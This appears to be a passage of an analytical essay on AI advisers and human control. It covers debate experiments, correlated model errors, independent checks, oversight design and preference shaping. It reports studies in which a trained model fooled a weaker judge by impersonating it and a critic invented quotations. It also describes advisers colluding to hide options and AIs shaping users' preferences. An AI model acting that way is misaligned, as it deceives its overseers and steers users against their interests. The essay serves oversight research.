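In the third version, the decision maker evaluates every AI beforehand and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She gets within 2ε of what an aligned adviser could give her, with no assumption about how the information overlaps. A hospital might choose a supplier this way. But the method requires the decision maker to know which adviser serves her best, and a patient who never learns whether she needed a filling can't tell which dentist does.

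Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable averages exist. They had an AI model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, then rate them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted mix of the reworded versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For films, where the target was real viewers' average rating, it had about 71% less. An unweighted average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. Weighted mixes of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

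These tests measured average error, whereas the theorem requires the largest error to be small. Rewording the instructions also produces errors that vary from one wording to the next, and these are the easiest errors to reduce by averaging. Using more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results, but no test had all the advisers biased in the same direction. In simulations of the third version with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and going from one adviser to two usually helped her considerably.

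### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. Each system tries only to win. Irving and his colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because they expected refuting a lie to be easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

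Early experiments gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but less when the judge could see it too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from passing on evidence, which a cooperative adviser could do alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win debates made judges about 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade had no such benefit. Judges were nearly as accurate when each side wrote its case without seeing the other's, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than hearing them reply to each other.

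Elasky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with programming and logic problems. A strong AI proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, it made no clear difference. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement had no measurable benefit.

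The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the problems had answers that a program could check. But a critic can do little to help a judge who has no way to test its claims.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. In its experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Some then read a short debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who talked to a single AI consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could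 be due to chance.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the debate group's accuracy started below 50%. If the debate had only confused people into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is half of the gain. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

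Debate improved the accuracy of one AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A user who asks a weaker AI to settle an argument between two stronger ones may therefore gain nothing.

Judges may also reward fluency instead of truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, the model did this in about 90% of its answers. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without the critic it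 peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

But the critic had also learned to fool the judge. In early trials with no word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the other side had misread the question. Letting the other side reply made the judge more reliable again.

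Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions side by side and asked which was better. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than it did without a rival. A competing adviser protects the judge only if it has a reason to find mistakes, and two advisers who compete to please the judge may both get worse. People seem vulnerable to the same tactics as the AI judges, since the AI persuaders studied by Hackenburg and colleagues outperformed human debaters mostly because they wrote more.

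### Advisers who make the same mistakes

An adviser cannot expose a rival's mistake if it makes the same one. Collina and colleagues suggest that a market could come to match the user's aims even if every developer tries to build an aligned AI and fails, because independent errors average out. By their formula, with four treatments and ten possible conditions, about 370 AIs would be enough to bring ε down to a tenth of the scale with 95% probability. A user has far fewer AIs to choose from, and those AIs' errors are not independent.

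*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three developers, on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. Among human forecasters, correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error by only about 15% compared with using one model. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 53%.

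Some of this correlation may reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. Two forecasters who both say 50% will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whatever happens. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the comparison isn't exact. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same problem with multiple-choice questions, by counting how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or built on the same base model, and between more accurate models. The most accurate advisers may therefore also be the most likely to give a user the same wrong answer.

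Discussion among similar models can make this worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, told some of them to start from a false belief, and let them deliberate after reading a debate. On panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

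A separate danger is collusion, where advisers agree not to expose each other. They have reason to do this only if they can gain as a group. When the doctor can choose only among drugs, the three medical AIs' aims add up to three times the patient's health plus a fixed bonus. Misleading the doctor in a way that harms the patient lowers that total, so at least one AI would lose by agreeing to it. If physiotherapy is also an option, the AIs can gain as a group by hiding it when it is only slightly better than the best drug.

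People who collude need to trust each other, because each might do better by breaking the agreement. Copies of the same AI model are likely to leave out the same things, so they may not need an agreement. A user who consults two products built on one model could get two answers that leave out the same fact and think the second confirms the first.

### Arguing over someone else's list

Advisers can disagree strongly without any of them proposing the best answer. Carro and colleagues wrote both statements that their debaters defended. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic could reject the proposed answer but not offer another. Collina and colleagues assume that the doctor already knows every treatment she could choose, so their theorem covers what she learns about those treatments but not how she finds them.

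When an adviser whose tastes were unrelated to the user's picked five of 1,000 options, she got her 167th choice on average. Rivals who only debate those five cannot improve on that result. If two rivals with different tastes each add five favourites, she chooses from 15 and gets her 63rd choice on average. If the rivals share the first adviser's favourites, they add no new options.

Someone who consults several AIs would therefore do better to ask each for its own options before showing it the others' lists. But an adviser has a reason to add an option only if it wants her to choose that option. If all the medical AIs favour drugs by 30 points, none of them gains by mentioning physiotherapy unless physiotherapy is at least 30 points better.

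## What do independent information and other safeguards buy?

Someone with no rival adviser to consult can still gather her own evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge thought 30% of defendants were guilty and convicted whenever guilt seemed at least as likely as innocence. She convicted 60% of defendants, and 70% of her verdicts were correct. Suppose she can now order a test that gives the right answer for 80% of guilty defendants and 80% of innocent ones, with errors that are independent of the prosecutor's evidence.

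### The judge's own test

Suppose 90 of 300 defendants are guilty. If the judge relies only on her test, it incriminates 72 of the guilty and 42 of the 210 innocent. Most of these 114 people are guilty, so she convicts them all and acquits everyone else. Her verdicts are correct for 240 of the 300 defendants, or 80%.

Suppose the prosecutor also presents the same evidence as before. His investigation clears 120 innocent people and incriminates 180, half of them guilty. Her test gives the correct result for 144 of those 180, so she judges 264 of the 300 people correctly, or 88%. But she convicts only 90. The prosecutor would have won more convictions by presenting nothing, since her test alone would have led to 114.

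He does better still if he designs his evidence around her test. His best investigation divides the defendants into two groups:

- Fifty people, of whom 40 are guilty. The judge is 80% sure of their guilt before she runs her test. If it points to innocence, her belief falls to exactly 50%, so she convicts all 50 whatever it shows.
- The other 250 people, of whom 50 are guilty. Her belief in their guilt is 20%. Her test incriminates 40 of the guilty and 40 of the innocent, which raises her belief about those 80 people to 50%. She convicts them and acquits the other 170.

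She convicts 130 people, or about 43%. She is right about 40 people in the first group and 200 in the second, which is again 80% of the total. The prosecutor's evidence gains him 16 convictions but makes her verdicts no more accurate than her test alone would.

If she knows his rule, she can't do worse than with her test alone, because she can ignore him. With some tests she does better. The table repeats the calculation for tests of different accuracy.

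| Accuracy of her test | Correct verdicts, test alone | Correct verdicts, he keeps his old investigation | Correct verdicts, he adapts | Convictions, he adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 76% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 87% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 90% | 39% |

A test that is right 60% of the time is too weak to change the judge's verdicts by itself. But it helps her, because the prosecutor has to make his evidence strong enough that she will convict even when the test points to innocence. With an 80% test, he would lose too many convictions by doing this, so he does better to rely on the test's false alarms instead. The judge is therefore right less often with an 80% test than with a 70% one.

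Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, found a similar reversal in a model of certifiers, who may prefer to commit to the worse of two tests. The reversal depends on the test being fixed. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, let the person choose how much to investigate and pay more for greater precision. Access to her own information helps her when there are two possible facts and two actions, but it can hurt her when there are more actions. Suppose an investor and her adviser agree on when to buy and when to sell, but he thinks she trades too much on any news. He keeps his reports vague to restrain her, and he makes them vaguer as her own research becomes cheaper.

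Cheaper checking can also leave people less well informed when evidence costs the adviser money. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) proves that this happens for some costs, because the adviser stops supplying evidence and people check more often but don't make up for the loss. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) likewise finds that better outside information can leave a person worse off when disclosure is costly.

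The prosecutor can adapt only if he knows how accurate the judge's test is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* proves that an adviser who knows the truth in each case can work out its accuracy from her decisions, without seeing her test results. He learns slowly, though, and under the paper's guarantee he needs about 16 times as many cases to halve his average shortfall. The proof also assumes that her test never changes, so replacing it from time to time would presumably set him back.

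### What makes a source independent

The judge needs a *source* that the prosecutor does not supply, such as a sample her own laboratory collected, to keep her test's errors unrelated to his evidence. Someone other than the prosecutor also has to control the *selection* of what the laboratory tests. *Timing* matters because he can design his evidence around her test if he learns about it beforehand, and because she may read an unclear result his way if she has already heard his case. If she needs an expert for the *interpretation*, the prosecutor must not have briefed that expert.

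A source can look independent even though it relies on the same evidence as another. Suppose the judge's laboratory retests the prosecutor's contaminated samples and incriminates the same 180 people. If the judge treats this as independent confirmation, she becomes 80% sure that each of them is guilty, but half are still innocent and only 70% of her verdicts are correct. A patient could make the same mistake after reading a leaflet, a newspaper article and an AI's answer that all rely on one manufacturer's trial.

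A second source also protects her less if the adviser can predict what it will tell her. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who may check a professional's recommendation with an AI assistant. The professional can often find out what the assistant will answer by asking the same AI.

For example, suppose a builder wants a homeowner to spend £60,000 on an extension and knows that her AI will suggest £40,000. If she always averages his figure and the AI's, he says £80,000 and she spends £60,000. If she never asks the AI, he says £60,000 and she spends that. He misses his target only when he doesn't know whether she will ask. If she asks half the time, his best figure is £64,000, and she spends £52,000 when she asks and £64,000 when she doesn't.

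The model assumes that she never suspects him of adjusting his figure. People may also be harder to steer than in the model, because they don't simply average the advice they get. Participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's 69-person experiment gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate, even after seeing recommendations from two AIs.

Independent knowledge also takes work to maintain. In a model that MIT describes, accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. Their learning also adds to what everyone else knows, so when they learn less, shared knowledge shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can then be better for people than very accurate AI.

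### Writing down one's own answer first

A person who records her answer before she asks an AI has at least one opinion that the AI hasn't influenced. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group wrote down their answers first, then pasted them into the AI for a second opinion.

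Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who first answered without it scored 75%, then 82% after seeing its advice. The 3-point difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Answering first therefore didn't help these doctors and may have held them back. But the AI was honest and scored nearly 90% on its own, so they had little to gain by sticking to their own views. The trial is a fair test of this safeguard's drawbacks, but not of how well it protects people from a biased adviser. The AI's second opinion may not have been independent. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but saw signs that it followed those answers anyway.

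People also move towards an AI's answer after recording their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own estimates to the AI's, and further under time pressure. At that average rate, if an AI's figures were all 10 points too high, pathologists whose own estimates were accurate would end up about 5 points too high.

People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) studied 27 people solving puzzles. When their first answer differed from an AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, and confident people are not always right.

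A written answer is still useful as a record. Someone who keeps her first answers can later count how often the AI changed her mind and check whether it usually moved her in the same direction.

Writing down options may help a person more than writing down an answer. If an adviser with unrelated tastes shows her his five favourites out of 1,000 options, she gets her 167th choice on average. If she first lists five other options, even at random, she gets her 91st on average.

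### Auditing the list and separating the roles

She could also pay someone to look for options the adviser left out. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and omits a better option from 20 of them. If an auditor picks 50 recommendations at random, he has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If he notices a missing option only half the time, his chance of catching at least one omission falls to about 40%. Checking 150 recommendations would raise that chance to about 79%.

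One omission could be an honest mistake, but if the missing options all compete with products sold by the AI's developer, the auditor has much better evidence of bias. To find those options, he has to search without the AI's help, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

The auditor should choose cases at random because an adviser that could predict the checks would need to be thorough only in those cases. Theory offers some indirect support for randomness. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, found that a person who wants an adviser to disclose more does best with a test whose results are partly random, even though another test would tell her more. In their model, however, the randomness is in the test's results, not in which cases she checks.

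Another safeguard is to have one adviser propose the options and a different one evaluate them. If the adviser who listed his five favourites also recommends one, and the person he advises follows him, she gets about her 500th choice. An evaluator who shares her tastes would pick her 167th from the same list, but he can't recommend anything the list leaves out. A separate evaluator wouldn't help the judge much if the prosecutor still chose which tests to run, because the prosecutor already reports their results honestly.

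The best field evidence for separating roles comes from the Chinese experiment in which doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients only when they expected to profit from the drugs. Separation takes more work when the second adviser has to study the whole case again. It also achieves little if the proposer and the evaluator are copies of the same AI model.

### Prompts to reflect, and advisers that stay silent

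Software can make a person stop and think before she accepts advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, together with explanations of the AI's predictions, made people less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't and helped them predict diabetes more accurately.

Changing how the AI presented its advice worked less well in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its reasons or highlighted passages. When the AI was wrong, people shown any of these formats made more mistakes than people who had no AI. Among those who saw only the answer, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and the online participants in about 76%.

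Reflection also takes time, and the pathologists relied on the AI more when time was short. Prompting someone to reconsider five options does not reveal a sixth option that they weren't shown.

An adviser could instead stay silent unless it has something useful to add. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, this made confident people more willing to accept later advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that difference could be due to chance. Accepting more advice did no harm in the experiment because all of it was sound. If the adviser were biased, the same effect would give it more influence.

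The silence may not explain the whole increase. On two of the earlier tasks, the comparison group's AI recommended a change even to people who had already chosen well, which may have made them less willing to follow its later advice.

The instructions said the AI would speak when its advice was likely to help, but the researchers had chosen the silences at random. Participants got no feedback that could have revealed this. A real adviser could stay silent whenever honest advice would cost its developer a sale, and users might think it was being careful.

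### Duties of loyalty

The law can also give an adviser a reason not to slant its advice. A *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer, has a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), a law firm's commentary, distinguishes this duty of loyalty from a duty of care, which requires competent work. Accuracy tests can show whether an AI is competent, but they don't easily show whose interests it serves. Ordinary product liability may not help either, because a product can be safe and work as its maker intended while favouring the maker over the user.

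ZwillGen suggests two ways to fill this gap. Lawmakers could impose fiduciary duties on companies that develop or deploy AI as a substitute for a professional. Similarly, under American pension law, anyone with discretionary control over a plan's assets owes duties to its members, even without dealing with them directly. Alternatively, lawmakers could broaden the definition of a product defect to include design choices that foreseeably lead to disloyal advice.

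These are legal arguments, and there is no evidence yet of how well such duties would work for AI. Loyalty doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. The Canadian financial advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves as well as their clients may have been loyal. A client also can't sue over slanted advice unless somebody discovers the slant, so enforcing the duty depends on audits or other independent information.

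ZwillGen also warns that one human adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 accounts run by AI. An adviser who works 2,000 hours a year would have 12 minutes a year for each account.

### Does a person in the loop measure anything?

Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on human supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux propose a minimum human presence for important decisions, which would differ between fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.

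They also propose *agency evaluations*. Developers already test what AI systems can do and whether they are safe, and these evaluations would also test whether a system reduces the number of people in the groups that can settle a decision, influences the outcome, or filters the alternatives people see. Organisations would track these changes over time and check whether they could give decisions back to people, which requires keeping staff who still know how to make them. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" to assess the effect of each new AI model.

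We learn little about who controls a decision by counting the people involved if an AI supplies all the options. Involving people still has some value, because a person who can say no, and knows what will happen if she does, need not accept anything worse than the status quo. But the voter in the school budget example had that power too, and she accepted a budget of 80 when she wanted 50, because refusing would have left it at 20.

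An agency evaluation could measure control more directly by varying the goals of people and AIs. Researchers could give the same AI two users with different goals and see whether the options it lists change. They could also give similar users AIs with different hidden goals and see whether the users' final choices follow those goals. The experiment with randomly sponsored books was a test of the second kind, and many people's choices followed the chatbot's goal. Repeating it across a series of connected decisions would show much more about capture than counting how many people approved those decisions.

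*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people exercise more of their control before the AI acts. In its example, a research leader has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose most of the benefit of having the secretary. Instead, she decides in advance what is confidential, which requests the secretary may decline and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects its records and revises the rules.

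This is much like the mayor's ceiling on the flood wall, but that ceiling worked because the mayor could measure the wall herself. The research leader learns what her secretary did from its own records and explanations. If the secretary declined an invitation she would have wanted and recorded it as low priority, she might find out only when the person who invited her called to ask why.

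## Would an AI that supplies the inputs and options set the direction?

The research leader relied on her AI secretary to tell her how her rules were working. Suppose an AI went further, supplying all the information behind someone's decisions and also drawing up her options. The argument that it would control where those decisions led has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What a person chooses depends on her beliefs, her options and her preferences.
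2. The AI supplies her beliefs and her options.
3. By varying these, it can lead her to choose any of a wide range of outcomes.
4. It picks among those outcomes according to its own aim.
5. So its aim sets the direction, although she makes every choice herself and nobody overrides her.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is overstated, because people still learn things from friends, newspapers and what they see for themselves. Even the developers of Atria Dawn adopted an AI's proposal for only about a sixth of their goals. Earlier examples support the third premise. The prosecutor could move the conviction rate anywhere from 0% to 60%, and the school superintendent could get any budget from 20 to 80.

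The fourth premise requires the AI to have a steady aim. An AI that recommended law school on Monday and nursing on Tuesday, for no particular reason, would affect a student's life without taking it in any direction. She would lose some control without the AI gaining any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can lose control without an AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

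### Changing one aim at a time

We can test the argument by changing one party's aim at a time in the school budget example. In the table, an AI takes the superintendent's place and the status quo stays at 20. The AI gets the budget closest to its own ideal among those the voter will accept.

| Her ideal | The AI's ideal | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 80 |
| 45 | 90 | 70 |
| 50 | 100 | 80 |
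| 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 |

When the AI wants 90, lowering the human's ideal by 5 points lowers the budget by 10, while raising the AI's ideal to 100 changes nothing. When the AI wants 55, the budget is 55 for any ideal of hers from 37.5 to 100. She sets the range of possible budgets and the AI chooses within it, so neither decides the budget alone.

By this test, both have a lot of influence. If her ideal budget is 50, the AI gets exactly what it wants whenever it wants a budget between 20 and 80. But if the AI wants 90, moving her ideal from 20 to 55 moves the budget from 20 to 90.

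Having influence doesn't mean that she is well served. When the AI aims for 55, a small change in her ideal has no effect on the outcome, but she ends up only 5 points from her ideal. When it aims for 90, a small change in her ideal has a large effect, but she ends up 30 points away.

Some proposed standards for human control test only whether the human's choices affect the outcome. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) requires that human choices "truly shape the ultimate outcome". In its example, a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. The voter's situation meets that standard, since her refusal always takes effect and her ideal budget can affect the actual one. A fuller test would also vary the AI's aim and check whether the outcome changes.

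*Who Does What?* (2026) places 17 roles for language models on a spectrum from AI control to human control. It puts roles such as data processor closer to human control, because the AI only carries out intermediate steps for people to consider. But an AI would supply a person's beliefs and options through those steps. An AI that only summarises job applications could have more influence over who gets hired than one that openly recommends a candidate.

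### In control of what?

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success isn't guaranteed. They arrange goals in four levels. For example, a woman's wish to do useful work is an *ideal*, her decision to become a nurse is a *strategic* goal, her choice of college is *tactical*, and filling in the application form is *operational*. If an AI fills in the form, she gives up some control at the lowest level but keeps it at the others.

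They therefore think that anyone making a claim about control should specify who has it and at what level. In one of their examples, a delivery driver steals his truck and everything in it. He controls the truck, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. They connect such conflicts between levels to the principal-agent problem.

This seems to support the usual division of labour, in which people choose the goals and AI works out the details, but people also revise their goals when they see how the details are going. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of *sensing* the situation, *deciding* what to do and *intervening*. If the AI that fills in the woman's form also tells her that nursing colleges will probably reject her and that hospital administration would suit her better, she may change her strategic goal. She would make that decision herself, but the AI would have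 done the sensing. To keep control of the higher level, she needs another way to find out how the lower levels are going, such as telephoning a college.

### Can she refuse, reason or replace her way out?

The voter can always say no and keep the status quo, but that protects her only if she knows what the status quo is. If the AI convinced her that saying no would leave the schools with nothing, it could get the full 90.

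The status quo can also get worse as people come to depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the authority to shut an AI down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going without it. For example, a hospital that has let an AI schedule its operations for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can do it. The hospital can still refuse the AI's next proposal, but refusing now means cancelling operations. The paper says that people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it.

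Another objection is that a person who reasons correctly about evidence does no worse than if she had relied on her prior beliefs. That limits her loss, but within that limit an adviser can still greatly influence what she decides, as the prosecutor did with the judge.

The limit also fails if her prior came from the AI, even if the AI told her nothing false. Suppose a new judge takes over and asks an AI for the court's record. It truthfully reports that the court convicted 60% of past defendants. If she assumes they were all guilty, her prior for the next defendant is 60%, and she will convict everyone before seeing any evidence. Half of the convicted people were actually innocent, but she can't discover that from the record.

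An AI that wants what the person it serves wants would have the same influence but do her no harm. Their aims can match in two ways, however. Suppose her ideal is 50. One AI might have an ideal of its own that happens to be 50, and another might aim for whatever she wants, so both propose 50. If her ideal moves to 45, the first AI still proposes 50, which she accepts, while the second proposes 45. Only the second adjusts to what she wants, like the surgeon who changes his advice when his patient mentions her violin.

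Changing only her aim therefore shows which kind of AI she has, even if she has been happy with its advice for years. But this test doesn't make her safe, because if the developer changed the second AI's aim to 60, she would get 60.

She could also replace the adviser. Suppose a rival AI would propose 50, and switching would bother her as much as a budget 10 points from her ideal. She will then accept at most 60, so the threat of leaving protects her much better than the threat of refusing. But if her current AI convinces her that the rival would propose 75, switching looks worse than refusing, and the AI can get 80 again. To guard against this, she would have to learn about rivals from someone else. She may also not want to, since people in Shi and colleagues' experiments became more willing to choose an AI after talking to one.

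### When advice changes what she wants

The argument so far has treated her preferences as her own. One could object that nobody's preferences are entirely their own, because parents, schools, friends and advertisements shape them too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, say that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, noting that schools try to teach fairness and health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

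Still, these influences usually come from many people who want different things. If one teacher had wanted something else for her pupils, they would probably still have made most of the same choices later. An AI that supplied most of a person's information for years would be different if changing the AI's aim changed most of what that person came to want. Advice from one AI model could also reach millions of people at once.

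Influence at that scale doesn't require persuasion. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds, which shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts by a tiny amount per person. In another study, researchers asked people to leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections, and those people became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Taking an AI adviser away from a random group of users for a few weeks could similarly show how much of what they wanted depended on it.

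Even small changes in what people want can matter. Suppose people get used to whatever they have, so that each year the voter's ideal moves, say, a tenth of the way towards the current budget. The AI's preferred budget stays at 90 and the status quo stays at 20.

| Year | Her ideal, starting at 50 | Budget | Her ideal, starting at 45 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 45 | 70 |
| 2 | 53 | 86 | 47.5 | 75 |
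| 3 | 56.3 | 90 | 50.3 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 90 | 53.3 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 62.7 | 90 | 56.6 | 90 |

Her original ideal now affects only how soon the AI gets 90. If the AI's target had been 55 instead, she would have ended up wanting about 55. The boundary she was supposed to set therefore comes to depend on the AI's target too. After enough years, she wants almost exactly the budget she gets. Her agency loss is then close to zero by her new preferences, but 40 points by her original ones.

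Kanwal and Tran argue that we therefore can't tell from an AI's success at satisfying people's stated preferences whether it respects those preferences or has shaped them. An AI may have an incentive to shape them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes earlier work that found recommender systems, the software that picks what to show people online, gain from shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The second AI in the previous example, which aimed for whatever the voter wanted, could succeed by changing its proposals or by changing what she wanted.

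Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI may change a person:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she should still approve of what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
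- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The voter example shows how hard it is to make such limits work. The voter would eventually approve of the budget of 90 because the AI had changed her, so the AI would satisfy reflective endorsement. It could do this without telling her anything false. Bounded influence would help only if the limit were very tight. If the AI could shift her ideal by just 5 points, to 55, she would accept 90. With a limit of 2 points, it could get her to accept 84.

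Someone also has to decide what her preferences would have been without the AI. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor may be best compared with a human tutor, but that comparing an AI's effects with those of no intervention would be a mistake if the person's existing preferences came from addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which an AI could act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often prevent the AI from acting.

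Requiring the AI to keep the voter's options open would help her most directly, because she could choose 50 if it proposed 50 as well as 90. But this requirement applies only when the AI is unsure what she wants, and an AI that had spent years shaping her preferences might be quite sure.

Ji describes cases like the voter's using a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person *opts* when she faces a major decision and makes it her own, *converts* when someone forces new values on her, and *drifts* when she gets somewhere through habit or circumstance. Ji argues that an AI can make drifting look like opting. The voter approved every budget, but she never decided to become someone who wanted 90. She could have drifted and still be happy with the result, because the distinction concerns only how she got there.

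### Joining brains to AI

Some people in the AI industry think humans should respond to more capable AI by merging with it. In a 2017 blog post quoted in McGill's *The Merge* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "merge" had already begun: "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when". According to The Nation (2026), the post also argued that people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a bigger one) or work out how to merge successfully. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise suggests that people will need to merge with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

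In January 2026, OpenAI announced it was investing in Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to develop *brain-computer interfaces*, devices that connect a brain directly to a computer. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says these devices will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". It describes Merge Labs' mission as combining biological and artificial intelligence to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience".

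Present devices do much less than this. Merge Labs has raised $252 million but is still in early research, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. Its competitor Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded, first implanted a device in a person in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine article about that patient, Noland Arbaugh, explains that fine wires in his motor cortex pick up electrical signals, which let him move a cursor by thinking about it. He is paralysed from the neck down and previously had to use a stick in his mouth.

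In 2026, Neuralink connected an implant to Grok, an AI agent from another of Elon Musk's companies. The participant, who can no longer speak because of a nerve disease, gives Grok a command by trying to say it, and Grok carries it out on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a Polish news report, notes that Neuralink has tested this with only one person and has published no detailed figures on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

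*Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports a separate early result in which one participant wrote 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors. That is about half the speed of ordinary speech. It could make an enormous difference to someone who can't speak, but it doesn't connect him to an AI any more closely than talking connects everyone else.

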